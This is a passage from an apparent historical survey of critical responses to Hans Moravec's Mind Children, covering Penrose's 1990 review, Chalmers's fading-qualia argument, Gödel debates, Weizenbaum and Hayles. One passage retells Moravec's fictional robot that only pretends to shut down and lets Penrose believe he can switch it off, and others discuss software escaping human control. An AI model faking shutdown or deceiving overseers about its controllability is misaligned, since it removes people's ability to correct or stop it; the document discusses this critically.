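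Easton returned to the book when he reviewed *Robot* for the same magazine. In *The Reference Library* (1999), he explained that Moravec called robots our children because our minds make us most distinctively human, so the creations of our minds would be our children "in the more important sense". But Easton was summarizing Moravec's view ten years later, and the passage does not show what he thought of it in 1989.

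Two other reviewers are known mainly from the praise the publisher reprinted. In *The Guardian*, a reviewer named Woolley called Moravec an "intellectual joyrider" and his book a party that nobody should spoil, however much it disturbed the neighbors. Eric Bobinsky of *Byte*, a computer magazine, thought the book had the accuracy of a college textbook and the appeal of a good novel. The publisher also quoted Waldrop's remark that the book was a "comprehensive and highly readable survey" of robotics, but left out his doubts about whether the future Moravec predicted was desirable.

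## Roger Penrose's review of 1990 and the replies

Roger Penrose (1990) argued that Moravec was wrong to expect conscious machines in *Matter Over Mind*, a review of *Mind Children* published in The New York Review of Books on February 1. Waldrop and Leithauser had complained that Moravec took such machines for granted, but neither had argued that he was wrong to expect them. Penrose was an Oxford mathematician famous for his work on black holes. The year before, he had published *The Emperor's New Mind*, a long book against the idea that a mind is a computer program.

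Penrose thought Moravec's forecast depended on whether human thought is only computation. If it is, he argued, computers will eventually do even the work that now requires intelligence, and they will almost inevitably become people's masters. If it is not, computers will stay subservient however fast they become. He complained that people who doubt the computational view risk being called "unscientific", and that those who give in to it then feel obliged to accept that machines will succeed humans.

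### Three views of computation and consciousness

Penrose set out three views that he thought a reasonable person could hold. One was strong AI, which he took to imply that even a system of cogs and wheels could be conscious. He associated another with the philosopher John Searle, whose "Chinese Room" argument returned in the disputes over *Robot*. On this view, the brain is a physical system, so it presumably obeys equations that a large enough program could solve. A robot running that program would act just as a person does, but it would understand nothing and feel no pain, because computation alone does not produce consciousness. Penrose himself held the third view. He agreed with Searle about consciousness, but he also believed that conscious thinking depends on physical processes that no computer of the present kind can even simulate.

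| | Does the right computation produce consciousness? | Could a computer simulate the brain? | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | Yes | Yes | Conscious machines overtake them |
| Searle's view | No | Yes | Unconscious machines overtake them |
| Penrose's view | No | No | They stay in charge and give society its purpose |

Penrose's own view requires exact physical laws that no computer program can follow. Mathematics has many rules of this kind. For example, every program either stops eventually or runs forever, but no program can correctly tell which will happen for all programs. Penrose wrote that the laws underlying the physical world "could certainly" have this character, but this shows only that it is possible, and he could not point to a known law that has it. He conceded that Moravec might never have heard of the idea. He was less forgiving of Moravec for ignoring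 Searle, who had promoted his own view forcefully for years.

In a letter to The New York Review of Books later in 1990, Searle also corrected people who had simplified his position. He denied believing that being made of transistors rather than neurons would prevent a computer from being conscious. He held that particular biological processes in brains cause consciousness, and that any other conscious system would need the same causal powers. Penrose's summary is consistent with this, since it describes an objection to the program, not to the silicon.

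The worst future in the review is one in which Searle is right but engineers act as though strong AI were true. Computers would then outdo people, conceivably within Moravec's forty years, without being conscious. If people also gave up their bodies, as Moravec hoped, "insentient robots" would have replaced conscious people on Earth. From outside, this future would look exactly like the one Moravec welcomed, and the robots would presumably claim to be conscious.

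This objection to the desirability of succession works only if the machines lack minds, but it has force even without proof that Searle is right. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that he is right has a strong reason not to hand the world over until the question is settled. Moravec could reply that waiting also does harm, because people who might have transferred will die in the meantime, but that harm is far smaller than the permanent loss of all consciousness.

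Penrose conceded a good deal on the assumption that strong AI is true. On that assumption, he wrote, Moravec's case "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one", though scientists knew too little about what the parts of the brain do for such extrapolations to carry much weight. He found Moravec's comparison with the retina more careful than the argument of other forecasters, who had promised intelligent machines sooner because transistors switch about a million times faster than neurons. He objected mildly to the timing, saying that forty years might be unrealistically short, but he offered no date of his own and did not dispute the growth of computing power. He also said that if strong AI were true, people would ultimately have to face something like Moravec's future, but he gave no reason for thinking that replacement by conscious machines would be bad.

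### Spiders and the conscious millionth

Moravec had ranked the robots of the 1950s with bacteria and those of the 1980s with spiders. Penrose remarked that he would like to see a robot the size of a spider spinning a web. He thought "equivalence" was the wrong word for such comparisons, because a spider's nervous system does a few tasks superbly but could never do the calculations that scientists routinely give to computers. A general-purpose computer that could do everything a spider does could also do a vast number of other things, which would make it enormously superior to the spider.

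The objection weakens the retina calculation less than the ranking of animals. In the calculation, Moravec counted the instructions an ordinary computer needs to do the retina's work, so he had already included the extra computation needed when a general machine does a special job. He had no such count for spiders. He compared the raw power of a computer with the estimated power of a nervous system, which leaves open whether anyone can write a program that reproduces a spider's behavior. In *After Life*, Moravec went further and wrote that machines already had "mental lives as rich as those of insects", a claim that a figure for computing power can't support.

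Penrose thought Moravec had only partly dealt with this, in his discussion of "top-down" and "bottom-up" research. Penrose took "bottom-up" to mean computers that learn from experience, such as neural networks, while Moravec used it mainly for his own program of building robots that could see and move before they could reason. Learning from experience might remove the need to program every detail of a spider's behavior, but people would still have to design most of the abilities of Moravec's robots.

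Another of Penrose's questions was harder for Moravec to answer. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had suggested that the sensory and motor parts of the brain might have a million times the effective computing power of the conscious part. Penrose asked how strong AI could explain why only the smaller part is aware. A supporter of strong AI can answer that awareness depends on the kind of computation, not the amount. But Moravec had not said which kind, and without knowing that, nobody could tell whether a robot with a human's computing power would be conscious.

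### The push button and fading awareness

Penrose quoted the robot surgeon passage at length and called it one of Moravec's "more horrific" ones. He still expected volunteers if the operation ever looked practical. But he wrote that the action of the cerebral cortex is subtle, and that a patient might well not notice when a small part of it stopped working. As the surgeon removed more of the brain, less of the patient's conscious self would remain to notice anything, so awareness would disappear unobserved, whatever the computer might go on to do.

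Moravec's push button can't show that this is wrong. As long as the program sends the right signals, the rest of the brain does what it would have done anyway. It forms the same judgments and produces the same words, including the words "I feel no difference". If the program is accurate, the patient is certain to give this report whether or not any experience has disappeared:

P(report of no difference | awareness continues) = P(report of no difference | awareness fades) = 1

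A result that is equally likely under both hypotheses does not support either one, and pressing the button a hundred times does not change that. Comparing the present with a memory does not help either, because the patient has to rely on the same brain to remember.

But Penrose conflated two kinds of loss that a patient might not notice. The first is a small loss of function, such as a slightly worse memory for faces, which a doctor can still discover with a test. Moravec's surgeon also compares the program's signals with those of the tissue and displays any discrepancy on a screen. If Penrose is right that neurons do something no computer can simulate, mismatches should eventually appear there, and the surgeon should stop. The second is a loss that no test could reveal, which is possible only if the simulation is perfect and still not conscious, as Searle believes but Penrose does not.

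The best-known answer to the undetectable kind of loss is David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), in which he imagines a surgeon replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. If the all-silicon system at the end has no experiences, then either consciousness vanishes completely when some single neuron is replaced, which would be a break unlike anything in the known laws of nature, or it fades gradually.

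Chalmers asked what the fading would be like for Joe, a patient halfway through having his neurons replaced with chips, who is at a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only tepid pink and murky brown, and he complains about the noise but hears a distant rumble. By hypothesis, his brain and chips process information just as well as his neurons did, so he is not confused, distracted or mentally ill. He is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers found this much harder to believe than the alternative, that experience does not fade and the silicon system is conscious too.

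Chalmers also described a device very like Moravec's button. Suppose that replacing a person's neurons with silicon made a red apple look blue. Chalmers reasoned that somewhere in the series of replacements, changing no more than a tenth of the brain must make a noticeable difference. A surgeon could install that tenth as a backup circuit with a switch. As the switch went back and forth, the apple would look blue, then red again, and the person would notice nothing, however closely he looked. Chalmers thought this absurd because it would be so strange for a healthy mind to miss such a large change. He did not propose to settle the question by experiment, because the subject would certainly report that nothing had changed, and he agreed that such a report proves little.

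Searle had imagined a different patient, who realizes in horror that he is going blind while he hears his own voice report seeing red. Chalmers replied that nothing in the patient's brain could form this new belief, since the remaining neurons work as they always did and Searle would probably not attribute the horror to the chips.

Penrose's patient feels no horror and has less and less self with which to notice. This resembles falling asleep, when, as Chalmers accepted, awareness fades. But a drowsy person also stops functioning normally and does not insist on being wide awake, while Moravec's patient would go on talking sensibly about the operation to the end. If the simulation is good enough for that, Penrose has to accept somebody like Joe, unless he denies that any chip could do a neuron's job. Chalmers saw little evidence for such a denial, but said that it would not affect his principle,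 which concerns only systems that preserve the brain's organization. Chalmers's argument is therefore a reply to Searle and does not apply to Penrose's own view.

Philosophers have continued to look for ways to resist Chalmers's argument. Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, considered a case in which the front of the brain receives exactly the same input as before. He thought it not at all absurd that introspection would then miss a real change in experience, which is close to Penrose's point. Andreas Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reported a related objection from the philosopher Ned Block. Block argued that if Joe's introspection is so inaccurate, then something is wrong with him, and Chalmers begs the question by counting him as healthy just because his organization is intact.

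Mogensen tried to resist the argument without supposing that Joe is mistaken. The reply assumes that an experience is a single pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that only brain activity can be an experience. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear whether the thing producing it still counts as a brain. Halfway through, there is no fact about whether Joe still has his original vivid experience, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. He definitely does not have a paler experience instead, so he is not misreporting one. The idea is ingenious, but it depends on two controversial assumptions, that consciousness has vague boundaries and that experiences are patterns of the whole brain.

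Chalmers offered his argument as a reason to find conscious silicon plausible, not as a proof. It still provides that reason, but Moravec needs more. Chalmers replaced neurons one for one, while Moravec let the surgeon merge clumps of neurons into more efficient programs, which might change the organization that Chalmers required to stay the same. Even a conscious program with all the patient's experiences might be a different person. Penrose touched on this objection to pattern identity in one sentence, without arguing for it, when he listed among Moravec's unjustified speculations the idea that a person could pass into a computer that had merely gathered masses of information about them.

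### Raising the dead

Penrose mainly complained that Moravec did not separate established fact from wild speculation. McCarthy had asked in 1986 for more frankness about wishful thinking, but Penrose was much harsher. He enjoyed science fiction and thought it could stimulate scientists, and he would not have objected to Moravec's fantasies if Moravec had presented them as fiction.

Penrose used Moravec's discussion of resurrecting the dead as an example. Moravec argued that future computers could work out every detail of the past by running the equations of physics backward, as astronomers do to calculate where a planet used to be. Penrose called this a "total misconception". He said that no increase in computing power would make it possible, and that nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough to begin.

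The comparison with planets is misleading because a planet's path depends on a few large bodies and changes smoothly. The air in a room consists of countless colliding molecules, and a tiny error in the position of one soon changes the calculated paths of all the others. A calculation that started from slightly wrong data would quickly arrive at a past that never happened. The simulator Leithauser described makes random choices, so it doesn't need perfect data, but it cannot identify the real past.

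Penrose also objected to two stranger passages. In one, creatures in the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die according to simple rules, become self-aware, talk with their programmer and escape into the real world. In the other, a "doomsday computer" works by destroying enormous numbers of parallel universes. Moravec took this idea from a fictional suggestion by the science writer John Gribbin, and Penrose thought Moravec had got the quantum theory behind it rather wrong. The prediction of human equivalence does not depend on either passage. But both appeared in the same book as Moravec's authoritative account of real robots, and a reader without scientific training could not easily tell how much confidence each part deserved.

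### Software that evolves

Penrose's most original objection concerned computer viruses, fragments of code that pass from machine to machine when somebody copies an infected program. Malicious programmers had already written some that would wipe every infected disk on a chosen day, such as Friday the 13th, and other programmers had written "antibodies" to protect against them. Moravec, who wrote that "the fun has just begun", expected viruses to mutate as well. Those that copied themselves better would spread, and software would begin to evolve by natural selection.

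Penrose was alarmed by how calmly Moravec viewed a future in which humans had lost all control over their information systems. He wrote that natural selection among living things is ruthless, but that it has operated for billions of years and kept life on Earth fairly stable, at least until human technology arrived. Selection among programs would have no such record, and he found it almost inconceivable that anyone could ever trust it.

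Penrose gave a reason for this danger objection, whereas Waldrop had written only a single sentence about robot soldiers. His reason is weakened by the fact that biological evolution produced smallpox and several mass extinctions, which makes its long history less reassuring than he suggested. Random changes also break most programs, so evolution by accident is much slower than evolution with a programmer's help. But the worry does not depend on strong AI, since a computer virus needs neither understanding nor consciousness to spread and do damage. It therefore remains even if Penrose's own view of the mind is right. It is also hard to reconcile with his assurance that computers would then always stay subservient, because a machine can escape its owner's control without being clever.

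### The argument on Usenet

Before the issue's cover date, readers were already arguing about the review on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups that reached mainly universities and technology companies. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist at Rutgers University who signed himself JoSH, posted a criticism to the nanotechnology group. Alan Lovejoy (1990) quoted and answered Hall's criticism on January 25 in *Re: Review of Penrose's review of Moravec*.

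Hall described himself as a "candidate uploader" and said that Searle's position did not frighten him, because he thought it merely rationalized a belief in human specialness. He had more respect for Penrose, who had made a testable claim that would be proved wrong if engineers built smart machines.

Lovejoy, who worked at the telecommunications company AT&T Paradyne, asked why a natural brain should be able to use some physical process that an artificial one could not. He argued that nature builds brains, so no law of physics forbids building them, and that the failure of engineers so far proved nothing about the future. Hall pointed out in a note beneath the post that this did not address Penrose's claim. Penrose allowed that people might one day build a conscious machine if they discovered the physics he had in mind, and denied only that a computer of the existing kind could be conscious.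 The difference matters a great deal for Moravec, because mind transfer requires a mind to run as a program.

Lovejoy was more cautious than Hall about consciousness. He doubted that identical behavior proves identical inner experience, and called the question of whether machines could be conscious "really a separate issue" from whether they could behave like people. He based his belief that other people were conscious partly on their resemblance to him, in body as well as behavior. He argued that an artificial brain with the same mechanisms and structures as a natural one would almost certainly be conscious too. This argument supports consciousness in an artificial brain much better than in Moravec's patient, who ends up as software in a computer whose parts work nothing like neurons.

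A long discussion followed in the group on artificial intelligence, under the heading "Another letter to the New York Review". Ken Presting, of the computer maker Amdahl, argued that if a physicist can predict the future by deducing it from laws, a computer can make the same deductions. Radford Neal (1990), of the University of Toronto, replied in *Re: Another letter to the New York Review* that Penrose denied exactly this, and that Presting needed to imagine how Penrose could be right.

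Neal proposed a test that Penrose would pass if he were right. In the word problem for semigroups, one is given rules for replacing one string of letters with another and must decide whether they can ever turn one given string into a second. Mathematicians have proved that no program can answer every such question correctly. If Penrose announced that he could solve these problems, answered each within a reasonable time however hard it was, and was right whenever anyone managed to check, Neal thought it would be reasonable to conclude that Penrose's mind, and therefore physics, does something no computer can. A finite run of correct answers would not prove this, since a very large program might produce the same answers. But the test shows that Penrose's view is a scientific claim about what people can do, and nobody has come forward who can solve the problems this way.

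The Usenet writers concentrated on feasibility and did not discuss Penrose's alarm about evolving software, though it was a natural subject for a group devoted to machines that copy themselves.

### Gödel's theorem and Moravec's reply

Penrose based his argument that minds do more than compute on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem applies to any fixed system of axioms and rules, F, that covers arithmetic and never proves a falsehood. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence about numbers, G, that in effect states "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, then G would be false, but F never proves a falsehood. So F cannot prove G, which means that G is true. Penrose argued in his book that a mathematician can see that G is true although F can't prove it. Since this holds for any such F, he concluded that no program captures what mathematicians do.

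The weak point is the assumption that F never proves a falsehood. A mathematician who does not know this knows only that *if* F is reliable, then G is true, and a computer can prove that much as well. Hall (1990), in *MY review of Penrose*, called the mistake the "superhuman human" fallacy. People can't decide every statement either, he wrote, and human minds are not even consistent. (He still recommended the book, largely for its physics.)

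McCarthy (1990) made a similar reply in a draft review for the magazine *Reason*. He pointed out that a program for constructing the sentence G takes one line in the programming language LISP. He imagined Penrose asking a program to name its logical system so that he could produce a truth it could not prove. The program objects that this is like having to go first in a contest to name the largest number. A program, like a person, can strengthen a system by adding the statement that it is consistent, and can then strengthen the new system in the same way.

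In the same draft, McCarthy wrote, without mentioning Moravec, that major new ideas were still needed before computers could compete with people in all areas, and that those ideas might come within five years or take five hundred. He had left this point out of his report on *Mind Children*.

Moravec wrote to Penrose, and in 1992 a librarians' association printed his *Letter from Moravec to Penrose* in a volume that also contained talks by Moravec, Bruce Sterling and David Brin. He then reviewed Penrose's next book, *Shadows of the Mind*, for the journal *Psyche* in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (Moravec, 1995). The book includes a dialogue in which a man confronts a robot with a Gödel sentence for the program its robot society uses to certify proofs. The robot goes mad, and the man shuts it down with a secret control. Moravec's review continues the scene. The robot wakes up, having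 only pretended to shut down, and the man takes off a mask and turns out to be Penrose.

Moravec's robot points out that it can assert the Gödel sentence as well as Penrose can, by using its own proof system, which is independent of its society's. It then offers him another sentence: "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." If Penrose believes it, he errs either way, because it is either true, and he errs as it states, or false, and he believes something false. The robot can therefore see that the sentence is true, but Penrose can't believe it without making a mistake.

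The fictional Penrose objects that this is just the liar paradox in sloppy English, and he has a point, because Gödel's sentences are precise statements about arithmetic. The robot could make a better argument from the fact that Penrose never wrote down the Gödel sentence for the robots' program. He only named it, because the program had grown through decades of machine learning and no human could read it in a lifetime. Moravec used this to argue that Penrose understood the sentence only in general terms. It also means that Penrose could not check the program for errors, and without that check he was not justified in believing its Gödel sentence.

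The robot suggests that people cope with such puzzles by being inconsistent. It says that one part of Penrose's mind watches another, and that the two hold different beliefs that are never brought together. Moravec's example was a program that Herbert Gelernter wrote in the 1950s to prove geometry theorems. Before attempting a proof, the program measured a sample diagram to see whether the theorem looked true. Rounding errors sometimes made equal lengths come out unequal, but the faulty diagrams still made the program much more powerful. The example supports Hall's claim that a reasoner can be useful without being perfectly consistent.

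This answers the Gödel argument well, but Moravec did not return to the fading patient or the evolving software. In his joke, the robots are fond of Penrose, so they keep him alive and rejuvenate him. They have a model of his brain that predicts what he will say next, and they let him believe that he can switch them off. Moravec meant the scene to be affectionate, but a machine that fakes its own shutdown vividly illustrates the loss of control that had worried Penrose in 1990.

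In October 1995, *Psyche* published a further rebuttal, *Penrose is Wrong*, by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. Moravec kept teasing Penrose in *Robot*. Bryan Moss noted in a January 1999 post to a mailing list that the book had a comic strip about "a certain Roger".

### Whether computers have achieved insight

In the review, Penrose predicted that computers would never achieve "genuine understanding, insight, or intelligence", however fast they became. A hostile 1995 letter in Times Higher Education quotes him as saying that humans would always be cleverer than computers. Hall had noted in 1990 that people could judge such a prediction by what machines did, whether or not the machines were conscious.

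In 2026 AI systems settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If solving such problems takes insight, computers have it and Penrose's prediction was wrong. If he replied that genuine insight requires awareness, no achievement by a computer could count against his view. He would also have given up most of what separated that view from Searle's, which was the claim that computers can't match what conscious brains do.

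A narrower part of Penrose's view, that the brain relies on noncomputable physics, could still be true. A computer may find proofs by methods unlike a mathematician's, so its success does not show that a program could simulate a human brain. Finding a proof also does not require anything noncomputable, because a formal proof is a finite string of symbols that a program can check. A program that tried every string in order of length would eventually reach any existing proof, though it might take longer than the age of the universe. Computer proofs do make noncomputable physics in the brain less likely, because Penrose inferred it from mathematicians' insight, and ordinary computers now make discoveries of the same kind without it.

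The proofs don't help decide whether the machines are conscious, because strong AI and Searle's view both allow that a computer could prove any theorem a person can. The two views differ only on whether the computer experiences anything as it does so. Lovejoy wrote in 1990 that behavior could be tested but that nobody had a test for consciousness. Penrose thought the most dismal future was one in which computers surpass people within the forty years Moravec predicted but feel nothing. That future is harder to dismiss now than when he described it.

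## Moral and cultural criticism between the books, 1990 to 1999

On February 1, 1990, Joseph Weizenbaum lectured on *Mind Children* at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. Weizenbaum was born in Berlin to Jewish parents and fled Nazi Germany in 1936. He later taught computer science at MIT and wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, then became one of his field's harshest critics. He called the lecture *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage*, "Artificial intelligence as the final solution to the human question", after the Nazis' name for the murder of the Jews. Like Penrose in his review, he doubted that Moravec's plans could work, but he thought this mattered much less than why anyone would want them to.

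Weizenbaum said he had first met such ideas some twenty years earlier, in a seminar with Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT. Someone asked which side the participants would take if human beings came into conflict with intelligence in the universe. Weizenbaum recalled that he alone voted for humanity. His colleagues could not understand why *Mind Children* horrified him, because everything in it seemed obvious to them. In his view, Moravec had only put into print what researchers had been telling one another for 25 years.

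He had read about 25 reviews of the book and complained that every one asked whether Moravec's plans were feasible and missed the point. This was unfair to Waldrop and Leithauser, who had asked a year earlier whether the future Moravec described would be a good one. In a newspaper interview the next day, he softened the complaint, saying the reviews were mostly about feasibility.

### The comparison with *Mein Kampf*

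English-speaking readers probably know Weizenbaum's complaint that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf* from a single sentence in *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 profile of Moravec for *Wired*. The earliest known record of the comparison is from the Klagenfurt interview, five years earlier. Uschi Loigge, of the Austrian newspaper *Kleine Zeitung*, reminded Weizenbaum that he had compared the two books in "another interview", for their consequences and their contempt for human beings. Loigge did not name that interview, so his original wording is unknown. Weizenbaum did not dispute her account, and he went on to explain what he meant.

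In the 1920s, he said, people had thought *Mein Kampf* trivial. They trusted that Germany was a country of laws and did not believe what they read. He thought people were treating Moravec's ideas the same way, as too absurd to need an answer. He said he feared these ideas, not the robots. In the lecture he had also argued that the book prepared readers to accept mass death, because an atomic war seems less terrible to someone who expects humanity to disappear anyway.

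Bernhard Pörksen, who knew Weizenbaum well, pressed him harder in a later conversation, which Pörksen published as *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*. He asked what Nazi racism could have in common with a professor's fantasies. Weizenbaum granted that Moravec did not practice the Hitler salute in front of a mirror, but said that Nazi racism and Moravec's ideas shared "the degradation of the human" and the dream of a perfect new man, who must be created at any cost. The Nazis had called Jews vermin, and Minsky called the brain a "meat machine". Weizenbaum thought both metaphors destroyed reverence for human beings and so made their end seem bearable.

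Moravec gave Weizenbaum some grounds for the comparison with the Nazis by writing that very little would be lost when people faded away. But the comparison is otherwise poor. The Nazis chose their victims and killed them by force, whereas Moravec expected his whole species, himself included, to retire or to move into machines. Calling the victims vermin also set them apart from their killers, but if everybody is a machine, nobody has a reason to think his neighbor less human than himself. Weizenbaum did not name anyone who had become more willing to kill after coming to see the brain as a computer. A weaker version of his argument is more convincing: people who think nothing valuable would be lost in human extinction have less reason to prevent it, whatever the cause.

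He was astonished that Harvard University Press had published the book without comment, but he did not want to ban it or tell a publisher what it could print, and he admitted that these feelings conflicted. He did think research should have limits. When a listener asked how scientists could know where to stop, he answered that nobody can fix the minute when day becomes night in Klagenfurt, yet everyone knows that midnight is night. His example of a clear case was a germ designed to attack a single race, which he said scientists should refuse to work on. This test is sensible for a single project with an obvious purpose, but it gives little help with succession, which Moravec expected to come from a long series of useful products, beginning with robots that could clean a floor.

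Weizenbaum also suspected that the researchers, nearly all of them men, envied women's ability to bear children and wanted to produce better children that would never die. Platt later raised a more personal version of this idea with Moravec, whose treatment for cancer at about thirty had left him infertile. Moravec replied that he had been obsessed with robots long before then. Even if the researchers did have such motives, that would not be evidence that the outcome they wanted would be bad.

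A German translation of *Mind Children* came out in 1990, and in March the magazine of the weekly *Die Zeit* published Moravec's *Der Mensch als Maschine* (1990), "The human being as machine".

### Whether a mind can leave its body

Weizenbaum called feasibility a secondary question, but he also argued that machines would lack the experiences on which some human understanding depends. He asked his audience to think of a hand on someone's shoulder. The hand might be a lover's or a policeman's, and how a listener understands the phrase depends on experience. (He was proud to say that he had been arrested himself.) Such experiences require a shoulder, and he did not think an artificial one would be the same. In the interview, he said that he had understood *King Lear* at 23 and again at 40, but understood it differently at 67, with four daughters. He thought no machine could have the life history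 that such understanding requires.

This objection is reasonable against a robot built from scratch but much weaker against mind transfer, because Moravec's patient has had a shoulder for decades and remembers it. Weizenbaum needed to show that those memories could not survive copying. He argued that people know a great deal they cannot put into words, so no string of bits could represent a human being. But the surgeon in Moravec's scenario copies nerve signals, which do not have to be put into words. A Beethoven quartet cannot be put into words either, yet earlier in the lecture Weizenbaum had described one stored on a compact disc as an enormous number that a machine could copy a thousand times without loss.

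The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles criticized Moravec more fully in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She began with the robot surgeon passage, which she called "a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare". She wondered how someone as intelligent as Moravec could believe that a mind would stay the same in an entirely different medium, and she looked for the answer in the history of the word *information*.

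In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon published a way to measure information in any kind of message. If a source sends each possible message *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the average information per message, in bits, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, whether it is sent by lamp, drum or telephone. Shannon deliberately left medium and meaning out of his measure of information because engineers needed to compare very different signals. Hayles argued that other scientists then went, without justification, from measuring information without regard to its medium to imagining that information needed no particular medium. Donald MacKay, a British physicist, had proposed defining information by the change a message makes in the person who receives it. His definition would have tied information to particular bodies and situations, but it was much harder to calculate,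 and scientists adopted Shannon's. Hayles concluded that scientists had chosen to separate information from bodies, and that writers like Moravec took this separation for a fact of nature.

Her history makes Moravec's assumption look less inevitable but does not show that it is false. He could agree that information always needs a physical medium, since he proposed moving the mind from one medium, the brain, to another, a computer. His case depends on whether that change matters to the person, which cannot be settled by tracing the origins of a definition.

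Hayles's insistence on the body exposes a gap in Moravec's position. Pattern identity defines a person as the process in the head *and body*, yet his surgeon copies only the brain. Hunger, hormones and a racing heart affect how people think and feel. If these are part of the process, the operation leaves some of the person behind even by Moravec's standard. He partly recognized this in "Pigs in Cyberspace", an essay from the early 1990s, where he wrote that people cut off from their senses do badly, and that transplanted minds would therefore nearly always need the illusion of a body. A good enough simulated body might supply what is missing, but the program would have to reproduce much more than the surgeon had scanned.

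Hayles objected that Moravec kept an old-fashioned idea of the self, as an independent owner of a body who could now trade it for a better one. She did not oppose the posthuman as such, and she hoped for a future in which people used information technology while accepting that they were mortal. Her description of Moravec's idea of the self fits the patient on the operating table better than his distant future, in which individuals dissolve into a shared pool of memories. She mainly disputed that a mind could be transferred unchanged and that people should want this. She was not much concerned with Moravec's predicted dates or with machines that might turn on people.

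### Downloading as escape

The critic Mark Dery was more drawn to the idea than Hayles was. In *Escape Velocity* (1996), a book about the digital counterculture, he attacked the wish to leave the body behind. RealTime's review, *Countering cyber desire*, named Moravec, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the scholar O. B. Hardison among his targets. Yet Dery admitted that he loved Hardison's "magnificently lonely vision" of a human mind loaded into a space probe and gliding off on solar sails.

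He was more troubled by *The Silicon Man*, a novel by Charles Platt, who later profiled Moravec. Its hero is copied into a computer against his will and realizes that he will never hold his wife and child again. A simulated body would not console him, because his family is somewhere else. His suffering is a reason to forbid copying people by force, but a volunteer whose family came along would avoid most of it.

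Dery raised a more general worry in his introduction, part of which Howard Rheingold quoted in *Escape Velocity*, his notice of the book. After the transfer, Dery wrote, people might discover that "an ineffable something had gotten lost in translation". He illustrated this with a character from Pat Cadigan's novel *Synners* who can no longer remember what having a body feels like, and who wants to scream but has nothing to scream with. The character has lost something definite, which an engineer could try to restore, but an "ineffable" loss is harder to assess because by definition nobody can say what it is. Dery questioned whether the whole person would survive, but did not argue that part of the person must be missing.

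Dery's political objection was stronger. He linked the enthusiasm for downloading to the Second Coming, the capitalist belief in endless progress and the Marxist belief in the victory of the workers, all of which promise that history will end well. He thought that people who expected to escape through technology would neglect the social and environmental problems around them. Roger Clarke's *Book Review of 'Escape Velocity'* (1996) described the myth Dery was attacking as one in which minds leave the planet, so that people are free to use it up. The objection applies even if mind transfer never works, because hoping for it would be enough to cause the neglect. Dery did not test whether Moravec's readers cared less about pollution than other people.

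Moravec partly answered Platt by saying that a comet, an unstable sun or an incurable disease might one day destroy life on Earth, and that people would survive such things only by changing themselves. This is a good reason to be able to live elsewhere, but a weaker reason for machines to replace the people who stay, and it does not help with problems that already exist.

Critics often compared Moravec's ideas to religion. An essayist in the Dutch magazine *Mediamatic* called *Mind Children* "a giddy assortment of near crackpot ideas" and thought that, with a few changes, it could serve as a pitch for a mystical sect. Moravec partly agreed with the comparison, telling Platt that his ideas about resurrection were in some ways close to those of early theologians. The resemblance might explain the book's appeal, but it does not show that his predictions were wrong.

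The essay also raised an objection to Moravec's timing that most reviewers had missed. Its writer asked "who's going to pay for it?" and argued that computers would become a million times more powerful only if somebody strongly needed them to. The writer's examples were the Romans, who had steam engines but used them only in parades, and aircraft, which stopped growing once they had an upstairs cocktail lounge. Moravec had drawn his curve on the assumption that demand would continue. Customers did keep buying, and computers improved faster than before.

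### Moravec's angry reviewers and his admirers

Moravec was aware of the hostility. In the mid-1990s he wrote a second book, *Mind Age: Transcendence Through Robots*, which Bantam canceled before publication. He had sent the manuscript to Easton, who reviewed it for *Analog* but then had to shelve the review. Easton (1997) made the review public in *Moravec's Mind Age*, a message to a mailing list, and quoted Moravec's account of how critics had received *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that there had been many nice reviews, but "an angry few brandished words like 'horrific,' 'nightmare' and 'immoral.'" Penrose had used the word "horrific". Moravec added that at least one reviewer had been "too irate to publish".

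Easton found the anger curious, because readers of science fiction had known such ideas for years. He thought both sides held their beliefs with almost religious conviction, and he was inclined to side with Moravec. His summary of the last chapter shows how Moravec answered his critics. Moravec borrowed the form of Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and replied to nine objections, including that machines have no souls, have no inner experience and do only what people program them to do. All nine are reasons to doubt that machines can think. The nearest to a moral objection is that thinking machines must be impossible because the consequences would be too dreadful. That is a bad argument, and neither Waldrop nor Weizenbaum had made it. They feared what would happen if such machines were possible, and none of Moravec's nine replies addresses that fear.

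Poovan Murugesan was one of the few angry reviewers. Platt quoted him calling Moravec "a loose cannon of fast ideas" who suffered from "irresponsible optimism", but did not say where the review had appeared, and Moravec left it off his own list. Murugesan may have meant that the optimism raised false hopes or that it hid real harm. It is unclear from the two phrases which he meant, so his objection cannot be firmly classified.

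Moravec's admirers described him almost as oddly. The novelist Richard Kadrey called him a cross between Dr. Faustus and Mister Rogers, the gentle host of a children's television program. Vinge, who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University, told Platt that Moravec was beyond the "wildest extremes" of other technological optimists, but quickly added that he meant this as praise. Vinge did not necessarily share Moravec's calm. In a 1993 essay predicting that superhuman intelligence would soon end the human era, he had listed the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result. Dike Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, was more straightforwardly impressed and called the forecast of machines equal to people by 2040 a "convincing extrapolation".

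### Robot companies that cheat

Platt's questions were the most practical anyone asked in these years. He visited Moravec at Carnegie Mellon, liked him, and typed while Moravec spent about an hour laying out the future. Moravec predicted that by 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people and would run whole companies.

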